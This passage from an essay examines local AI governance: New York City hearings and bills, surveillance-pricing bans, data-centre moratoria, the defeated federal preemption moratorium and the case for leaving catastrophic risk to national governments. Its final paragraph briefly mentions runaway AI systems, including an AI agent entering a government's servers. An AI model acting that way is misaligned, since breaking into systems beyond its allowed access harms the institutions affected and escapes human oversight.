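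No company made a binding commitment. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local governments. The hearing did not prompt the industry's call to slow down, which came about three weeks earlier.

The council doesn't seem to have voted on any of the bills since the hearing. A recent state bill suggests what they may face. New York's legislature voted almost unanimously to make generative AI platforms display a warning that their output may be inaccurate, as ChatGPT and some others already do. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November, after trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Her stated reason was that it would also cover art and fiction and might violate free-speech protections.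 That is a serious legal objection, so lobbying may not have decided the matter. Still, a ban on unvalidated AI systems will probably meet stronger resistance than a one-line warning did.

### Prices and data centres

Cities have had more success with matters they already regulate. On 12 November 2026 New York's council voted 44–5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data such as browsing history, location or shopping habits to charge people different prices for the same thing. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that violations carry fines of up to $1,000 each, but that qualifying small businesses can correct the problem first. Seattle passed the first such city ban in September, and Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have state bans.

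This law addresses harms that a council can describe and measure in dollars. One investigation the council cited found that a grocery delivery platform charged some customers up to 23% more than others. Another found that the price of a television rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the shopper pulled into the shop's car park. If the city counts each sale as a violation, a retailer that made 10,000 such sales could owe up to $10 million.

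Uber objects that the ban will make it harder for small restaurants with little money for marketing to reach customers. The objection is plausible, because a restaurant that sends a discount only to people who haven't ordered for a month is using their data to set a price. The council evidently thought the benefit to shoppers outweighed that drawback.

Finding violations will be harder than defining them. A shopper can notice a price that rises as she parks, but she can't see what her neighbour paid. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection will investigate complaints, an approach it has already struggled with in enforcing the hiring law. It would find more violations by having several testers request the same item at the same time and comparing their prices.

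Cities also have power over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, because these need land and electricity. Four companies proposed five large data centres in Seattle that would have used the equivalent of a third of the city's current electricity demand. Common Dreams reports that more than 98,000 residents sent letters asking for a pause and that two of the companies dropped their plans during the campaign. In June the council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium, alongside a resolution to study the effects. The reporter belongs to groups that campaigned for the moratorium, and the article doesn't establish why the two companies withdrew.

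Other cities have used the same power more cautiously. Jordan (2026), in *Local Leaders Navigate AI Governance, Infrastructure and Community Conversations*, describes a moratorium in Cleveland, whose council president wants time to get the zoning rules right without losing investment. Avondale, Arizona, let a project go ahead and secured the developer's support for a local grocery store, in an area that had struggled to attract investment. Residents packed public meetings there only after they could see the construction, when the city had less to bargain with.

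A moratorium reliably stops building in one place but does little about the dangers that worried Bloomington. A company that can't build in Seattle can build elsewhere, and the model it trains there will be available in Seattle anyway. If enough places refused, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, though nobody seems to have measured whether local moratoria have slowed any developer. The Seattle campaigners know their victory is limited and want to use the year to draft state laws on AI itself. By one council member's count, only one of nine state bills on AI and data centres passed in the preceding session.

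### The fight over the federal moratorium

The largest success that local governments claim is the defeat of the ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from the 2025 budget bill. Dowdall, writing for the National Association of Counties, credits "successful advocacy", though the association has an interest in telling its members that lobbying works.

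Counties had their own argument against the moratorium. The proposal tied federal broadband money to accepting it, and Dowdall warns that rural communities that rely on the money could suffer. Senators from rural states had reason to take that argument seriously. The National League of Cities also opposed the moratorium.

But 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, hundreds of state legislators and many child-safety campaigners also objected. The decisive moment seems to have come when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise she had just negotiated with the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz, because she feared it would leave children and musicians unprotected. After it collapsed, almost every senator voted to remove the provision, including Cruz, so the 99 votes overstate how strongly the Senate opposed the moratorium.

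If the counties and cities had stayed silent, the moratorium would probably still have failed, because governors and attorneys general have more influence over senators. The associations may have changed some votes earlier, but no public record shows how many. They also made it easy for small counties to take part, since a county official could copy their arguments into a letter. Since the moratorium failed, the president's executive order of December 2025 and new bills in Congress have revived the threat of preemption.

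Nonprofits seem worried enough to join such coalitions. In the 2026 NTEN and Bridgespan survey, 74% called the misuse or loss of control of powerful AI very urgent. That figure combines two fears, so a charity worried about fraudsters with cloned voices counts alongside one worried about human extinction. The 41% who take part in peer groups or coalitions aren't necessarily campaigning, because many of these groups meet only to compare tools.

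### Should cities leave catastrophic risk to national governments?

There is a strong case for leaving frontier AI safety to the leading labs and national governments. A city can't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and it can't stop a developer from training one in another state or country. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Only national governments can negotiate and enforce an agreement like that.

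Local attempts to bind others on national questions also tend to fail in court. In 1988 voters in Oakland, California, banned nuclear weapons work in the city, and a federal court struck down the law two years later. These debates also take council time that could go to local problems. Bloomington's debate on extinction did nothing for residents who get wrong answers from a government chatbot. In testimony in New York, EPIC urged the council to address the harms that AI already causes there.

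Menin replies that national governments haven't adequately regulated AI. She told Gioino that New York regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. Gioino lists a federal AI bill that stalled in 2017 and nine closed-door Senate forums in 2023 that produced no bill. By Menin's reasoning, a city that waits for Congress may wait for years while its residents bear the risk. Some companies might also accept New York's rules rather than leave such a large market, but few other cities can count on that.

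Her argument supports some local action better than it supports this particular one. Inaction in Washington doesn't give a city the expertise to judge a frontier model, and California and New York State have already passed laws on frontier developers. A state can hire specialists more easily than a city, and its laws cover more of the companies. A strong national standard from Congress would remove most of the case for New York City's validation bill. If Congress passes nothing, the city would still have to find qualified validators and survive a lawsuit.

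The objection is much weaker against resolutions and hearings, which don't interfere with anything a national government does. Bloomington asked Congress to act and claimed no power of its own over AI developers. Cities can also be victims of runaway AI systems, as Services Australia was, and then they hold evidence that Congress needs. If a council published when an AI agent entered its servers, how it got in and how long the developer took to report it, federal legislators would have facts about their own country that they might otherwise learn only from the developer.
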